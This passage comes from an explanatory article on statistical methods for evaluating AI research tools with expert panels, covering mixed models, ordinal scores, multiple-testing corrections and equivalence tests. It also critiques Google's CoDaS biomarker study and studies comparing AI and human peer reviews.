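In the notation of R, the statistical software they used, this is `rating ~ response_type + (1 | participant) + (1 | item)`.

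| Term | What it does |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Gives the average rating of the deep research sections |
| *b* × response type | Adds *b* if the response came from Omakase, so *b* is its average lead |
| Participant | Allows some people to score everything higher than others do |
| Item | Allows both responses to one question to score high or low together, which keeps the comparison within questions |
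| Residual | Covers everything else |

Response type is a fixed effect because the study compares those two types in particular. Participant and item are random effects, meaning the model treats them as samples from larger populations and estimates how much they vary. The two random effects are "crossed" when every expert reads every question. In the Omakase study, each question belonged to one participant, but the paper still calls the model crossed.

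The description includes no term that lets the lead differ between participants. This is a serious gap, because Barr and colleagues found that such models can have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates when people differ in which option they favour. *ScholarEval* (2025), which compares a system for evaluating research ideas with deep research, has the same gap. It uses a mixed model because each participant contributed several ideas, but the model adjusts only for each person's overall scoring level.

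The fuller model for an expert panel is `rating ~ system + (1 + system | rater) + (1 + system | question)`. The added `system` terms, called random slopes, let the gap between the systems vary by rater and by question. The Omakase data could support a random slope for participants, who each rated 12 pairs, but not for questions, because each response had only one rating. *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* (Barr, 2013) explains that real differences in the gap then cannot be distinguished from random error.

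A rough check suggests that Omakase's strongest result, its lead in actionability, would still be significant under the fuller model. In the worst case, each participant's 12 gaps would be identical, and the study would have ten observations instead of 120. Based on the published standard deviations, the standard error for actionability would then be at most 0.73 points, unless people who liked one response tended to dislike the other. The lead of 1.86 points is 2.5 times that, which is significant with ten people (p ≈ 0.03). The leads of 0.65 for relevance and 0.62 for timeliness would be only about one standard error, so those results depend on participants having fairly similar preferences.

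Statisticians disagree about whether to include every possible slope. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) accept that leaving slopes out can produce more false positives, but argue that including them all can lose a lot of power if some of the variances are very small (the dispute is summarised in *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*). For an expert panel, the slope for raters seems worth keeping, because experts often differ in which system they favour.

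With few raters or questions, the software may fail to fit the slopes. *The pleasure of effort* dropped its slopes for this reason, then tested the simpler model on 5,000 simulated datasets and found false positives in about 5% of them. This is weak reassurance, because the simulated outcomes were random numbers that contained no differences between people. A better check would simulate raters whose preferences between the systems differ but average to zero.

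The software can also estimate a variance as exactly zero, as happened in an early simulation in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026). The model then made no allowance for clustering, even though the data were clustered. Analysts should therefore check the estimated variances before they trust the p-value, because a zero based on three questions is very weak evidence that questions don't matter.

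### Scores as numbers or as ordered categories

All these methods treat a score as a number, so the step from 1 to 2 counts the same as the step from 4 to 5. Raters may not use the scale that way. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), Liddell and Kruschke searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert" scales, and found that every article analysing such data had treated the scores as numbers. They show that treating scores this way can create false differences, hide real ones and reverse the order of two averages.

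An invented example shows how a reversal can happen:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0% | 0% | 4% | 54% | 42% | 4.4 |
| System B | 5% | 8% | 13% | 18% | 56% | 4.1 |

The usual alternative is an ordered-probit model, which assumes that quality follows a bell curve and that raters turn it into scores using cutoffs. If the cutoffs lie halfway between the scores, these percentages fit an average quality of 4.4 for A and 4.8 for B. B's reports vary much more, so under the model, many of its 5s were well above the cutoff for that score.

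That inference depends on the bell curve, which nobody can check from the scores because the scale stops at 5. A is still the better choice for a buyer who mainly wants to avoid bad reports. Treating scores as numbers is reasonable when the systems' scores have a similar spread and don't crowd at one end. Otherwise, an ordinal model is worth fitting as well (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019, provide a tutorial), and the percentages are worth publishing so that readers can see why the two analyses differ.

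The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a common compromise. It ranks the gaps by size, ignoring their direction, then adds up the ranks of the gaps that favour each side. The Omakase test had 11 participants, and the ranks from 1 to 11 add up to 66. The ranks favouring questions from the current document added up to 57 and those favouring the other side to 9, which gave a p-value of 0.037.

*Learning Latent Volumetric Dynamics for Multimodal Goal-Conditioned Robot Manipulation of Hair* (2025), which used both approaches to analyse ratings of a hair-styling robot, describes the Wilcoxon test as free of distributional assumptions but unable to account for the structure of the ratings. This limitation matters for Elicit's use of the test on up to 29 pairs of reports from 17 evaluators, because some evaluators contributed more than one pair.

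The test still makes some assumptions. Ranking the gaps assumes that a drop from 5 to 3 is larger than a drop from 2 to 1, and a conclusion about the typical gap requires the gaps to be roughly symmetric. The test also needs at least six pairs, because with five the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625.

### Models for wins, losses and ties

For pairwise comparisons between two systems, the win difference is enough. With more systems, the Bradley-Terry model turns all the results into one scale by giving each system a strength, *s*:

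P(A beats B) = *s*A / (*s*A + *s*B)

If systems A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A beats B 67% of the time and C 80% of the time. The model can therefore estimate how A and C compare even if no expert compared them directly.

Davidson's version allows ties by adding a number, ν, that rises with the raters' readiness to call one:

P(tie) = ν√(*s*A*s*B) / (*s*A + *s*B + ν√(*s*A*s*B))

The chance that A wins is *s*A divided by the same denominator. In Feng and colleagues' medical comparison, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of its accuracy comparisons with GPT-5.5, lost 14.7% and tied the rest. These results give a strength ratio of 3.1 and a ν of about 1.57. With the same ν, two equally strong systems should tie 44% of the time. Gemini and Claude, which were almost level, tied 45% of the time, so the model fits that pair well.

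Both models assume that one strength describes a system everywhere. If biologists prefer A and economists prefer B, the model estimates an average that describes neither group. In a small study, a system may win every comparison, and its estimated strength is then infinite and unusable. Standard software also treats every vote as independent, so the confidence intervals should come from resampling whole raters or questions.

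### Forty-two tests

Four systems make six pairs, and testing each pair on seven dimensions makes 42 tests. If the systems don't differ, an average of about two tests (42 × 0.05 = 2.1) will be significant at the 0.05 level. Correlation between the dimensions doesn't change that average, but it makes false positives more likely to occur together.

Mandujano Reyes simulated six tests among four equally good models and found at least one false positive 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%.

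Holm's correction gives the same protection and finds more real differences. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, and divides by one fewer each time. At the first failure, the analyst stops and declares nothing further significant. Here is an example with four tests:

| p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
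| 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Significant |
| 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Significant |
| 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Not significant, so stop |
| 0.040 | None | Not significant |

Without a correction all four would count as significant, and with Bonferroni's only one would.

Meng applied Holm's correction for multiple testing to 24 comparisons, and Siangliulue and colleagues also used it. Elicit compared its reports with five tools on seven measures, for up to 35 tests, and mentions no correction. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) argues that it needed no overall correction, partly because each main analysis used only three statistical models, for accuracy, response time and confidence. Three independent tests at the 5% level still have a 14% chance of at least one false positive, so the argument is stronger for a study that named one of the three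 as its main outcome.

After correcting for 42 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0012 to be significant, which increases the minimum detectable difference by almost half. The analyst can avoid this by naming one main comparison in advance and presenting the other 41 as exploratory.

### "Statistically equivalently"

Elicit wrote that several tools "performed statistically equivalently" to its own on the five most important claims in each report, apparently because the Wilcoxon tests found no significant difference. But small studies often miss real differences, so a company could make any rival look equivalent by recruiting very few evaluators. The wording also helped Elicit on citation support, where Undermind had scored slightly higher.

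An equivalence test starts from the assumption that two systems differ by a meaningful amount and requires evidence that they don't. The team first sets a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter to users in practice, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at 5%.

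Elicit's reports averaged 4.3 out of 5 for the accuracy of the main claims and ChatGPT's averaged 4.2. Suppose the margin is half a point either way and there are 28 independent pairs. Elicit doesn't publish the spread of the gaps, so the standard deviations here are invented:

| Standard deviation of the gaps | 90% interval for Elicit's lead | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.22 to 0.42 | Equivalent within half a point |
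| 1.5 | −0.38 to 0.58 | Neither different nor equivalent |

Neither result would be statistically significant in an ordinary test, but only the less variable data would support Elicit's phrase. A very large study can also find a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter.

The team has to set the equivalence margin before it has the data, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, because almost any two systems are equivalent if the margin is wide enough. The paper also includes a null test, which compares two samples from one model. An expert panel could do the same by rating two runs of System A under different codes. If the planned analysis found a clear difference between the runs, the team would have good reason to check the analysis for a mistake.

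### How certain is a rank?

A ranking looks precise even when the scores behind it are nearly equal. One way to show the uncertainty is to give each system a range of ranks, based on the pairwise differences that remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of systems minus the number that are significantly worse.

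Mandujano Reyes compared six small, older language models on 1,497 multiple-choice questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. The published scores and standard errors imply which three, and so these ranges:

| Model | Correct answers | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 29.1% | 1 to 4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.8% | 1 to 5 |
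| Yi-6B-Chat | 27.1% | 1 to 6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 25.5% | 1 to 6 |
| Yi-6B | 25.3% | 2 to 6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 23.8% | 3 to 6 |

Even with far more questions than an expert panel could cover, any of four models could be the best. One of the three surviving differences was borderline. A mixed model gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033. Without that difference, the ranges for the two models involved, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, would have been wider.

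The analyst can also use the bootstrap to describe a ranking, by ranking the systems in each resample and counting how often each one comes first. This count is easy to explain, but it isn't the probability that a system is the best. If two systems are equally good, then in about one study in five, one of them will still come first in more than 90% of the resamples.

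## Judging a published study with fifteen experts and four systems

CoDaS is a Google system that searches data from smartwatches and phones for biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease or its severity. Its AI agents propose candidates, test them statistically, argue over whether they are sound and write a draft paper. In one dataset, for example, it found that people whose sleep duration varied more tended to have worse symptoms of depression. Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *CoDaS*, asked fifteen experts to judge its manuscripts and those of three other AI systems without knowing which system had written which. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who studied AI peer reviews.)

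The revised paper adds a second panel, in which 12 clinicians rated 17 individual biomarkers. This panel is easy to confuse with the first because both used seven dimensions and a five-point scale. All 17 biomarkers came from CoDaS, so the ratings can't show whether CoDaS is better than another system.

### The design and the results

The experts read manuscripts based on three datasets. Digital Wellbeing (DWB) covers depression in 7,497 adults, GLOBEM covers depression in 497 students, and WEAR-ME covers insulin resistance in 1,078 adults.

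In each of 21 sessions, an expert scored three manuscripts, one each from CoDaS, Biomni and Google's Data Science Agent. In each of another 13 sessions, an expert scored one manuscript, from Google's AI co-scientist. That makes 34 sessions and 76 assessments (21 × 3 + 13).

The experts scored each manuscript from 1 to 5 for novelty, soundness, presentation, plausibility, statistical validity, reproducibility and how well it acknowledged its limitations. They also made an editorial decision, as if for a leading medical journal, and flagged errors such as invented results.

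CoDaS's averages on the seven dimensions ranged from 3.1 to 4.1, and the other systems' averages ranged from 1.3 to 2.6. Across all seven, CoDaS averaged 3.74 (95% interval 3.42 to 4.06), the Data Science Agent 2.12 and the co-scientist 2.04.

| System | Accept | Minor revision | Major revision | Reject | Content experts would keep | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDaS | 2 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 56.9% | 3 |
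| Data Science Agent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 24.5% | 16 |
| Biomni | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 18.8% | 26 |
| AI co-scientist | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 30.4% | 9 |

These gaps are far larger than those in most published comparisons. CoDaS's lead of 1.62 points over the Data Science Agent is more than twice the standard deviation of CoDaS's scores (about 0.70, estimated from the published interval), so low statistical power is not the problem here.

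The "content experts would keep" column is harder to interpret because Kim and colleagues describe it in two different ways. They define it as the share of the manuscript an expert would retain in a revision, but their description of the rating form says that reviewers estimated the percentage of human effort saved. The two can differ, since an expert might keep most of the text and still have to redo the analysis, which is most of the work.

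### Probably three manuscripts from each system

Kim and colleagues never state how many different manuscripts each system contributed, but their agreement statistics suggest that everyone assigned to a dataset read the same ones. Nine of the 21 sessions covered DWB, four GLOBEM and eight WEAR-ME, which makes 70 pairs of sessions on the same dataset (36 + 6 + 28). The researchers calculated correlations for 60 different pairs of reviewers with at least three items in common. That is about the number to expect from shared manuscripts if a few pairs of reviewers had two datasets in common, since each pair counts only once.

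CoDaS therefore probably contributed three manuscripts, one per dataset. But an "item" could also mean a system's work on a dataset, in which case different reviewers may have seen different runs. The account of the study omits how the team chose which run to show.

The number of sessions per expert is also missing. With fifteen experts and 21 sessions, at least six sessions came from someone who had already done one. One published comment is from a reviewer labelled R16, although the panel had only fifteen experts. Perhaps someone signed up and never took part, but readers need to know whether the team excluded anybody's ratings.

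CoDaS did best on WEAR-ME, where two of the eight decisions were Accept and none was Reject. On the other two datasets, none of the 13 decisions was Accept and three were Reject. Kim and colleagues link this to CoDaS's validation process, which was most mature on WEAR-ME. That may be right, but with only one manuscript per dataset, an unusually good run could also explain the result.

### Redoing the tests

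The figure most likely to make headlines is that 18 of 21 decisions on CoDaS (86%) were not rejections. The exact 95% confidence interval would be 64% to 97% if the sessions were independent, but the true uncertainty is probably greater because some experts took part more than once.

This figure also includes eight major revisions as successes. Experts chose Accept or Minor Revision in only ten of the 21 decisions (48%, with an interval from 26% to 70%). In the other 11, they asked for major changes or rejected the manuscript.

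Kim and colleagues compared CoDaS with each rival using Fisher's exact test, which assumes that the two sets of decisions are independent. But in each of the 21 sessions, the same expert judged all three manuscripts. McNemar's test suits this design better because it uses only the sessions in which an expert's two verdicts differ. Experts rejected Biomni in all 21 sessions and CoDaS in three, so the verdicts differed in 18. McNemar's test then gives a p-value of 2 × 0.5^18, or about 0.000008. The published value is roughly 300 times smaller, but the conclusion is the same.

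The result also holds if each expert counts only once. Suppose an analyst kept one session per expert, always the one least favourable to CoDaS. Experts rejected CoDaS only three times, so at least 12 of the fifteen would still have treated it better than Biomni, and none would have treated it worse. The p-value would be at most 0.0005, provided all fifteen experts took part in these sessions.

So the experts clearly preferred these CoDaS manuscripts to Biomni's, but the study has only three datasets from which to judge whether CoDaS would also win on new ones. With the illustrative variances used earlier for planning, the 21 score gaps between CoDaS and a rival would be about as informative as seven independent gaps.

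A stricter check treats each dataset as a single observation. The published averages imply that CoDaS led the Data Science Agent by roughly 0.9 points or more on every dataset. A t-test on the three leads would then give a p-value of about 0.05 at worst, and below 0.01 if the leads were similar. Very few studies with three questions would produce p-values this low.

Kim and colleagues report two measures of agreement between reviewers: a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44, which they call low to moderate, and an ICC of 0.89, which they call excellent. The ICC is the reliability of a score averaged over several reviewers. The reliability of one reviewer is only 0.27 if the average covers all 21 sessions, or 0.53 if it covers seven, the mean number per dataset. Reviewers can also agree easily when one of three manuscripts is much better than the others, so the ICC is weak evidence of whether they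 could rank two good systems. The researchers sensibly advise readers to treat the study as evidence of a strong relative preference, not of high agreement on the scores.

### The co-scientist's separate sessions

Experts rejected the AI co-scientist's manuscripts in 11 of 13 sessions (85%, with an exact confidence interval from 55% to 98% if the sessions were independent). This comparison with CoDaS is weaker than the other two because the experts scored the co-scientist's manuscripts separately from those by CoDaS.

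CoDaS's manuscripts appeared alongside two very weak ones, which may have made them look better. In Asai and colleagues' study, the human answers seem to have gained about 0.8 points for coverage in this way. CoDaS led the co-scientist by 1.70 points, so a shift of that size would explain only about half the lead.

The two sets of sessions may also have differed in their experts or mix of datasets. Kim and colleagues don't say that they assigned experts to the two sets at random. Their tests for this comparison treat the sets as independent, which is wrong if some experts took part in both. They do label the comparison "auxiliary" and "unpaired" on their main chart, which gives careful readers some warning.

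The experts also ranked the four systems, which should help because a ranking compares them directly. CoDaS came first in nine of the 13 sessions that had a valid ranking of all four (69%, interval 39% to 91%). If the systems were equally good and the sessions independent, the chance of CoDaS coming first at least nine times would be about one in a thousand.

But it is unclear how experts could rank four systems in one session if they scored the co-scientist separately. They may have read the co-scientist's manuscript later and ranked it against the three they had already seen. In that case they would have known which manuscript was new and compared it with their memory of the others.

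The first places don't add up either. CoDaS had nine, the Data Science Agent two, the co-scientist one and Biomni none, which makes 12 for 13 sessions. The description of the blinding mentions labels from Model A to "Model D or Model E", so a fifth system may have won the other session, or the count could be a mistake. Neither explanation would change the winner, but a table of the 13 rankings would have shown which is right.

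In Google's announcement, *An AI tool for prioritizing candidate biomarkers from wearable sensor data*, Kim (2026) calls CoDaS the "Biomarker Discovery Framework" and says that experts scored this system, not the co-scientist, in the separate 13 sessions. That contradicts the paper and is probably a mistake. Kim also gives the experts' results without confidence intervals and omits the "auxiliary" label, so people who read only the announcement would not know that the co-scientist comparison is weaker.

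### Were the rivals built for this task?

CoDaS's developers designed it to analyse wearable data and write up the results. The other three systems had different purposes. Google designed the co-scientist mainly to propose research hypotheses. Technology Networks' *AI Co-Scientist Created To Accelerate Biomedical Research* describes Stanford University's Biomni as an agent that designs and develops biomedical research workflows. The Data Science Agent loads, cleans and explores the data, then fits prediction models, in a fixed sequence.

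The systems also did very different amounts of work. These are the figures for DWB:

| System | Running time | Estimated model cost |
|---|---|---|
| CoDaS | 8.3 hours | $3.91 |
| AI co-scientist | 7.0 hours | At least $2.79 |
| Biomni | 12 minutes | Under $0.05 |
| Data Science Agent | 3 minutes | Under $0.01 |

The Data Science Agent's language model produced about 1,400 tokens, or roughly a thousand words, for its report. Experts were unlikely to prefer that to a manuscript from a specialised system that had run all day.

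The co-scientist ran for nearly as long as CoDaS, so running time alone doesn't explain the results. The type of task put it at a disadvantage. One reviewer called its work "just suggestions of ideas", and another found it strong on new hypotheses but weak on testing them. These are fair criticisms of a data-analysis paper, but they are weak evidence of how useful the co-scientist is for generating ideas.

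Kim and colleagues call a separate set of benchmark comparisons "inherently asymmetric" because they compare CoDaS, a specialised system, with single models or general agents. The expert study has a similar asymmetry. A more informative comparison would have been with a general coding agent given the same Gemini model, eight hours and instructions to write a careful biomedical paper. Many researchers could set that up themselves, so they would want to know whether CoDaS is any better.

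Google built CoDaS, the co-scientist and the Data Science Agent, so Biomni is the only outside competitor. One advantage is that Juraj Gottweis, who led the work on the co-scientist, also co-wrote the CoDaS paper, so the team included someone who knew how to run the co-scientist. But Google has little to lose when its new system beats two of its older ones, and the study doesn't include a research product from OpenAI or Anthropic.

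The datasets may have favoured CoDaS as well. DWB and WEAR-ME come from Google's own health research, and some of the researchers behind them also worked on CoDaS. If the developers refined CoDaS while testing it on these datasets, it had an advantage over systems that had never been run on them. An outside group could check this by choosing new datasets after the developers had finished CoDaS.

### Could the experts recognise CoDaS?

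The blinding was better than in many studies. The team put every manuscript into the same template, randomized the labels for each session and didn't tell the experts which system it expected to win. It also tried to hide how many systems it was comparing, though the experts must have worked this out when they had to rank them on the form.

A shared template can't hide the difference between a thousand-word report and a full manuscript. CoDaS also runs 11 statistical checks on each biomarker and includes the results in the manuscript. These checks were evidently noticeable, since one reviewer, who would "never accept" CoDaS's work, was concerned about the amount of automated validation. An expert who had seen one CoDaS manuscript could probably have recognised the next, whatever its label.

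Recognising a manuscript as the same system's work is less serious than knowing that Google wants that system to win. An expert who worked at Google might well have known both. The panel came from eight academic and industrial institutions, but its description doesn't name them or indicate whether Google was one. The paper reports no test of whether the experts could guess the source. These "domain experts" had between 0 and 19 years of research experience, so at least one was a beginner by that measure.

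However, flaws in the rivals' manuscripts could explain their low scores without any favouritism. One reviewer noted that Biomni's manuscript reported strong biomarkers although its tables were empty. Another pointed out that the Data Science Agent had run 159 statistical tests without correcting for multiple testing. Reviewers should have objected to both flaws even if they knew which system had written each manuscript.

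The counts of flagged errors are less reliable than these examples. If nine experts notice the same empty table, it counts as nine flags. CoDaS's three flags may also mean that its errors were harder to find, since a long and competent manuscript takes more time to check.

### A good score for a weak result

The experts gave CoDaS's manuscript on the GLOBEM dataset an average score of 3.61, compared with 1.64 to 2.21 for its rivals, even though CoDaS's main model predicted depression poorly. The model had an AUC of 0.535 on this dataset, and the Data Science Agent's had 0.523. AUC is the usual measure for such predictions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

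A sound paper about a weak result can deserve a high score, but CoDaS automatically removes tables of prediction results from its manuscripts when the best AUC is below 0.55. If this rule applied here, the experts may not have seen a table showing that the model was barely better than guessing. Biomni apparently had no such rule, and a reviewer criticised it for an AUC of 0.517.

At least one of CoDaS's GLOBEM findings has since failed a check. The first version of the paper listed a measure of evening phone calls among the best-validated signs of depression. In the revised version, Kim and colleagues mark it as unstable, because its correlation with symptoms changed from −0.145 to +0.435 in data they had set aside for checking. The 12 clinicians gave the measure 1.75 out of 5 for validity, the lowest score of all 17 biomarkers. If the manuscript that the fifteen experts read presented the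 measure as a sound finding, they could not have discovered the reversal from the text.

### What the study can support

The paper's limitations section calls all the analyses exploratory but doesn't discuss the design of the expert study. The table applies the checks above to the claims a reader might take from that study.

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experts preferred these CoDaS manuscripts to those by Biomni and the Data Science Agent | Supported | The gaps are very large and survive a test with one session per expert |
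| CoDaS would beat those two systems on other wearable datasets | Strongly suggested | It led on all three datasets, but there were only three and two came from Google |
| CoDaS writes better data-analysis papers than the AI co-scientist | Suggested | The gap is large, but the sessions were separate and the rankings are unexplained |
| CoDaS makes fewer serious errors than its rivals | Suggested | Experts flagged far fewer, but may have counted the same fault many times and missed others |
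| CoDaS is better than a general agent with the same model and budget | Cannot show | The study had no such rival |
| CoDaS is a better research assistant than the co-scientist overall | Cannot show | The experts didn't test the co-scientist on the work it was designed for |
| The biomarkers that CoDaS finds are real | Cannot show | The experts judged manuscripts and had no new patient data |

### A better use of the same reading

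Seventy-six manuscript readings are enough for a much more informative study. The most useful change would be to drop the two weakest systems and compare CoDaS with one strong alternative, the general coding agent described above, on 12 tasks.

Finding 12 new datasets would be difficult, but the existing ones contain outcomes that the study didn't use. DWB includes scores for anxiety, stress and sleep problems, and WEAR-ME includes cholesterol and a measure of long-term blood sugar. An outside group could base some tasks on these outcomes and add others from datasets that Google didn't collect.

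Three experts would read both manuscripts for each task. That makes 36 pairs, or 72 readings, so each of the fifteen experts would read two or three pairs. The four remaining readings could repeat two pairs, to check whether an expert judges the same pair the same way twice. At the cost reported for DWB, 12 runs of CoDaS would cost less than $50.

With the same illustrative variances, this design could detect a lead of about one point on new tasks of this kind, while a study with three tasks could detect only a lead of more than two points. One point is still a large difference, but a specialised system that takes a team months to build ought to be at least that much better than a general one.

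The outside group would also run both systems, use the first completed manuscript from each and conceal which system wrote which until the analysis was finished. The main outcome would be which manuscript the experts would rather revise for publication. After choosing, they would guess which system had written each one. They would see every prediction result, including those that CoDaS normally removes. A separate test could have experts judge the co-scientist's hypotheses instead of its data analysis.

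## What a higher rating does not show

A large, well-analysed study can show that experts prefer System A's reports to System B's. But the experts may prefer A's reports because they are longer, or because they contain mistakes the experts haven't noticed. The preference may also disappear when someone acts on the reports or asks the systems different questions.

### Length

In the medical comparison by Feng and colleagues, OpenEvidence came first on all five quality dimensions and GPT-5.5 came last. GPT-5.5 also gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, while the other three systems' answers were similar in length. Raters could therefore have rated GPT-5.5 lower partly because its answers were shorter.

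Feng and colleagues checked this by stratifying, which means splitting the data into groups and analysing each one separately. For each system, they separated the comparisons in which its answer was the longer of the two from those in which it was the shorter. The table gives the win difference in each group.

| System | Accuracy, longer | Accuracy, shorter | Completeness, longer | Completeness, shorter |
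|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 35.9 | 17.2 | 54.6 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.1 | −20.9 | 16.1 | −39.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1 | −25.5 | 18.4 | −37.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | −23.2 | 29.2 | −41.4 |

Every system came out ahead on both dimensions when its answer was longer, although on accuracy only OpenEvidence's interval excludes zero. OpenEvidence was also the only system that stayed ahead when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain why it won. Length may explain much of GPT-5.5's last place on accuracy. GPT-5.5 was about level with its rivals when its answer was longer, but the interval is wide (−13.7 to 19.1) because it rarely wrote the longer answer.

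A longer answer can reasonably be more complete, but it is less clear why it should be more accurate, since each added sentence could introduce an error. The physicians may have taken detail as a sign of knowledge, which would be a halo effect, or the systems may have written more when they had found better evidence.

Length also mattered more for source quality than Feng and colleagues suggest. They call source quality the dimension least sensitive to length, saying that no system's result changed sign. But in their table, GPT-5.5 goes from −26.8 with the shorter answer to 4.6 with the longer one, and Gemini from −25.3 to 6.0.

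Stratifying by length is easy to understand but crude, because it treats an answer ten words longer the same as one twice as long. The comparisons in which Claude wrote the longer answer will also include many against GPT-5.5, the weakest system, so the analyst has to weight the opponents equally within each group.

Adjusting for length uses the actual difference in length. The analyst fits a model such as:

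A's lead = *a* + *b* × (length of A's report − length of B's report)

Here *a* is the expected lead when reports are equally long, and *b* is the additional lead associated with each extra word. Suppose A leads by 20 points, its reports are 1,000 words longer on average, and each extra 1,000 words is associated with 12 points of lead. The adjusted lead is then 20 − 12 = 8 points.

The 8 points left after adjusting for length may understate A's real lead, because the other 12 may not all be bias. Suppose A's extra 1,000 words describe the drug trials in older patients, which B's report left out. The adjustment depends only on word count, so it removes the credit for those trials just as it would for padding. A system that researches a question more thoroughly will often have more to write, and adjusting for length then removes part of the quality the study set out to measure. Leaving the lead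 unadjusted, however, rewards padding. It is best to publish both figures and have someone count the distinct, relevant points in a sample of the reports.

An experiment gives a clearer answer than either calculation. Researchers can shorten A's reports, as Asai and colleagues did with OpenScholar's answers, or pad some of B's reports with sentences that add nothing. If experts score the padded reports higher than the originals, they are rewarding length.

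### Rewriting human reviews in an AI's style

Style is harder to separate from substance than length is, because a word count can't measure it. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tried to separate style from substance by rewriting. They compared AI and human peer reviews of academic papers, but the same method would work for research reports.

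The papers were 124 drafts, mostly from the social sciences, that academics had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts for constructive reviews. Human reviewers wrote 134 reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the quality of the reviews they received as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers twice, once with only the human reviewers' instructions and once with a specially written prompt and web search.

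GPT-5.5 judged most of the comparisons. It saw each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. Three former editors of major journals also judged ten pairs each. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the editors didn't know that one review in each pair came from an AI.

King and Worthington worried that GPT-5.5's ratings might simply reflect a bias toward AI writing, which earlier research had found language models can have, so they had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026) gives the results of this test and of a separate one on pairs of similar length.

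| Comparison | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 134 pairs | GPT-5.5 | AI won 132, human won none, 2 undecided |
| Ten pairs per editor | Three former editors | Editors chose the AI review 26 times out of 30 |
| Human reviews rewritten in AI style | GPT-5.5 | No human review won |
| 44 pairs of similar length | GPT-5.5 | AI won all 44 |

Rewriting the human reviews barely changed their average score, which went from 5.93 to 5.87 out of 10, so GPT-5.5 was probably not rewarding tone. A careless rewrite could have blurred some of the humans' subtler points and hidden a small benefit from the new style, but that is unlikely to explain such a one-sided result.

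We can learn little from this test about whether style swayed the editors, because GPT-5.5 judged the rewritten reviews. To find out, someone could rewrite the AI reviews in the style of a busy professor and see whether editors still preferred them.

The scores for separate areas suggest that Claude's reviews were rated higher for their substance. Sina reports that comments on figures and tables averaged 2.95 in the human reviews and 7.57 in Claude's, and that many human reviewers didn't mention the figures at all. On sources, Claude won every comparison when it could search the web but only 62% when it couldn't, so looking things up is a real advantage. But scoring by area also favours a reviewer who writes something about everything over one who spends two pages on the paper's one fatal flaw. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, objects that a language model drew up the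 areas and that nobody compared them with a list made by people.

Sina emphasizes that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 87% of the time and with one another only 80% of the time. This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 understood the editors better than they understood each other. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review almost every time, so the 87% just reflects how often the editors chose it too, which was 26 out of 30 times. A judge that always picked the AI review without reading either one would have agreed with the editors just as often.

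The 80% is more informative because it suggests that all three editors judged the same ten pairs. If so, the figures imply that they preferred the AI review unanimously in seven pairs and by two votes to one in two more, and preferred the human review by two to one in the last. The human evidence would then cover ten papers, with a majority for the AI review on nine. The exact 95% interval for nine out of ten runs from about 55% to almost 100%. This is still good evidence that editors prefer the AI reviews, but it is much weaker than the 132 wins that made the headlines, all of which were judged by another AI.

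### Errors that experts miss

The editors hadn't read the papers, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), so they couldn't tell when a review described its paper wrongly. Experts who rate research reports at least know the field, but they have little time. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians took 127 seconds or less on half of their comparisons, including the time to read two answers and give five verdicts.

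Even in an hour, an expert can check only a few of the claims in a long report. Suppose a report contains 200 checkable claims, 5% of them wrong, and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take almost 17 hours. An expert who reads for half an hour and then checks six claims at random has only a 27% chance of finding an error. If a rival's report has twice as many errors, the chance is still only 47%. More raters help only if they check different claims, and they may all choose the same surprising ones.

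A claim-by-claim audit checks directly whether an answer's sources support its statements. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) describes software that does this in stages. The software splits an answer into separate statements, records which sources each statement cites, downloads the sources and has a language model decide whether each source supports each statement. Comparing the citations with the model's decisions shows which citations are accurate and which statements none of the listed sources support.

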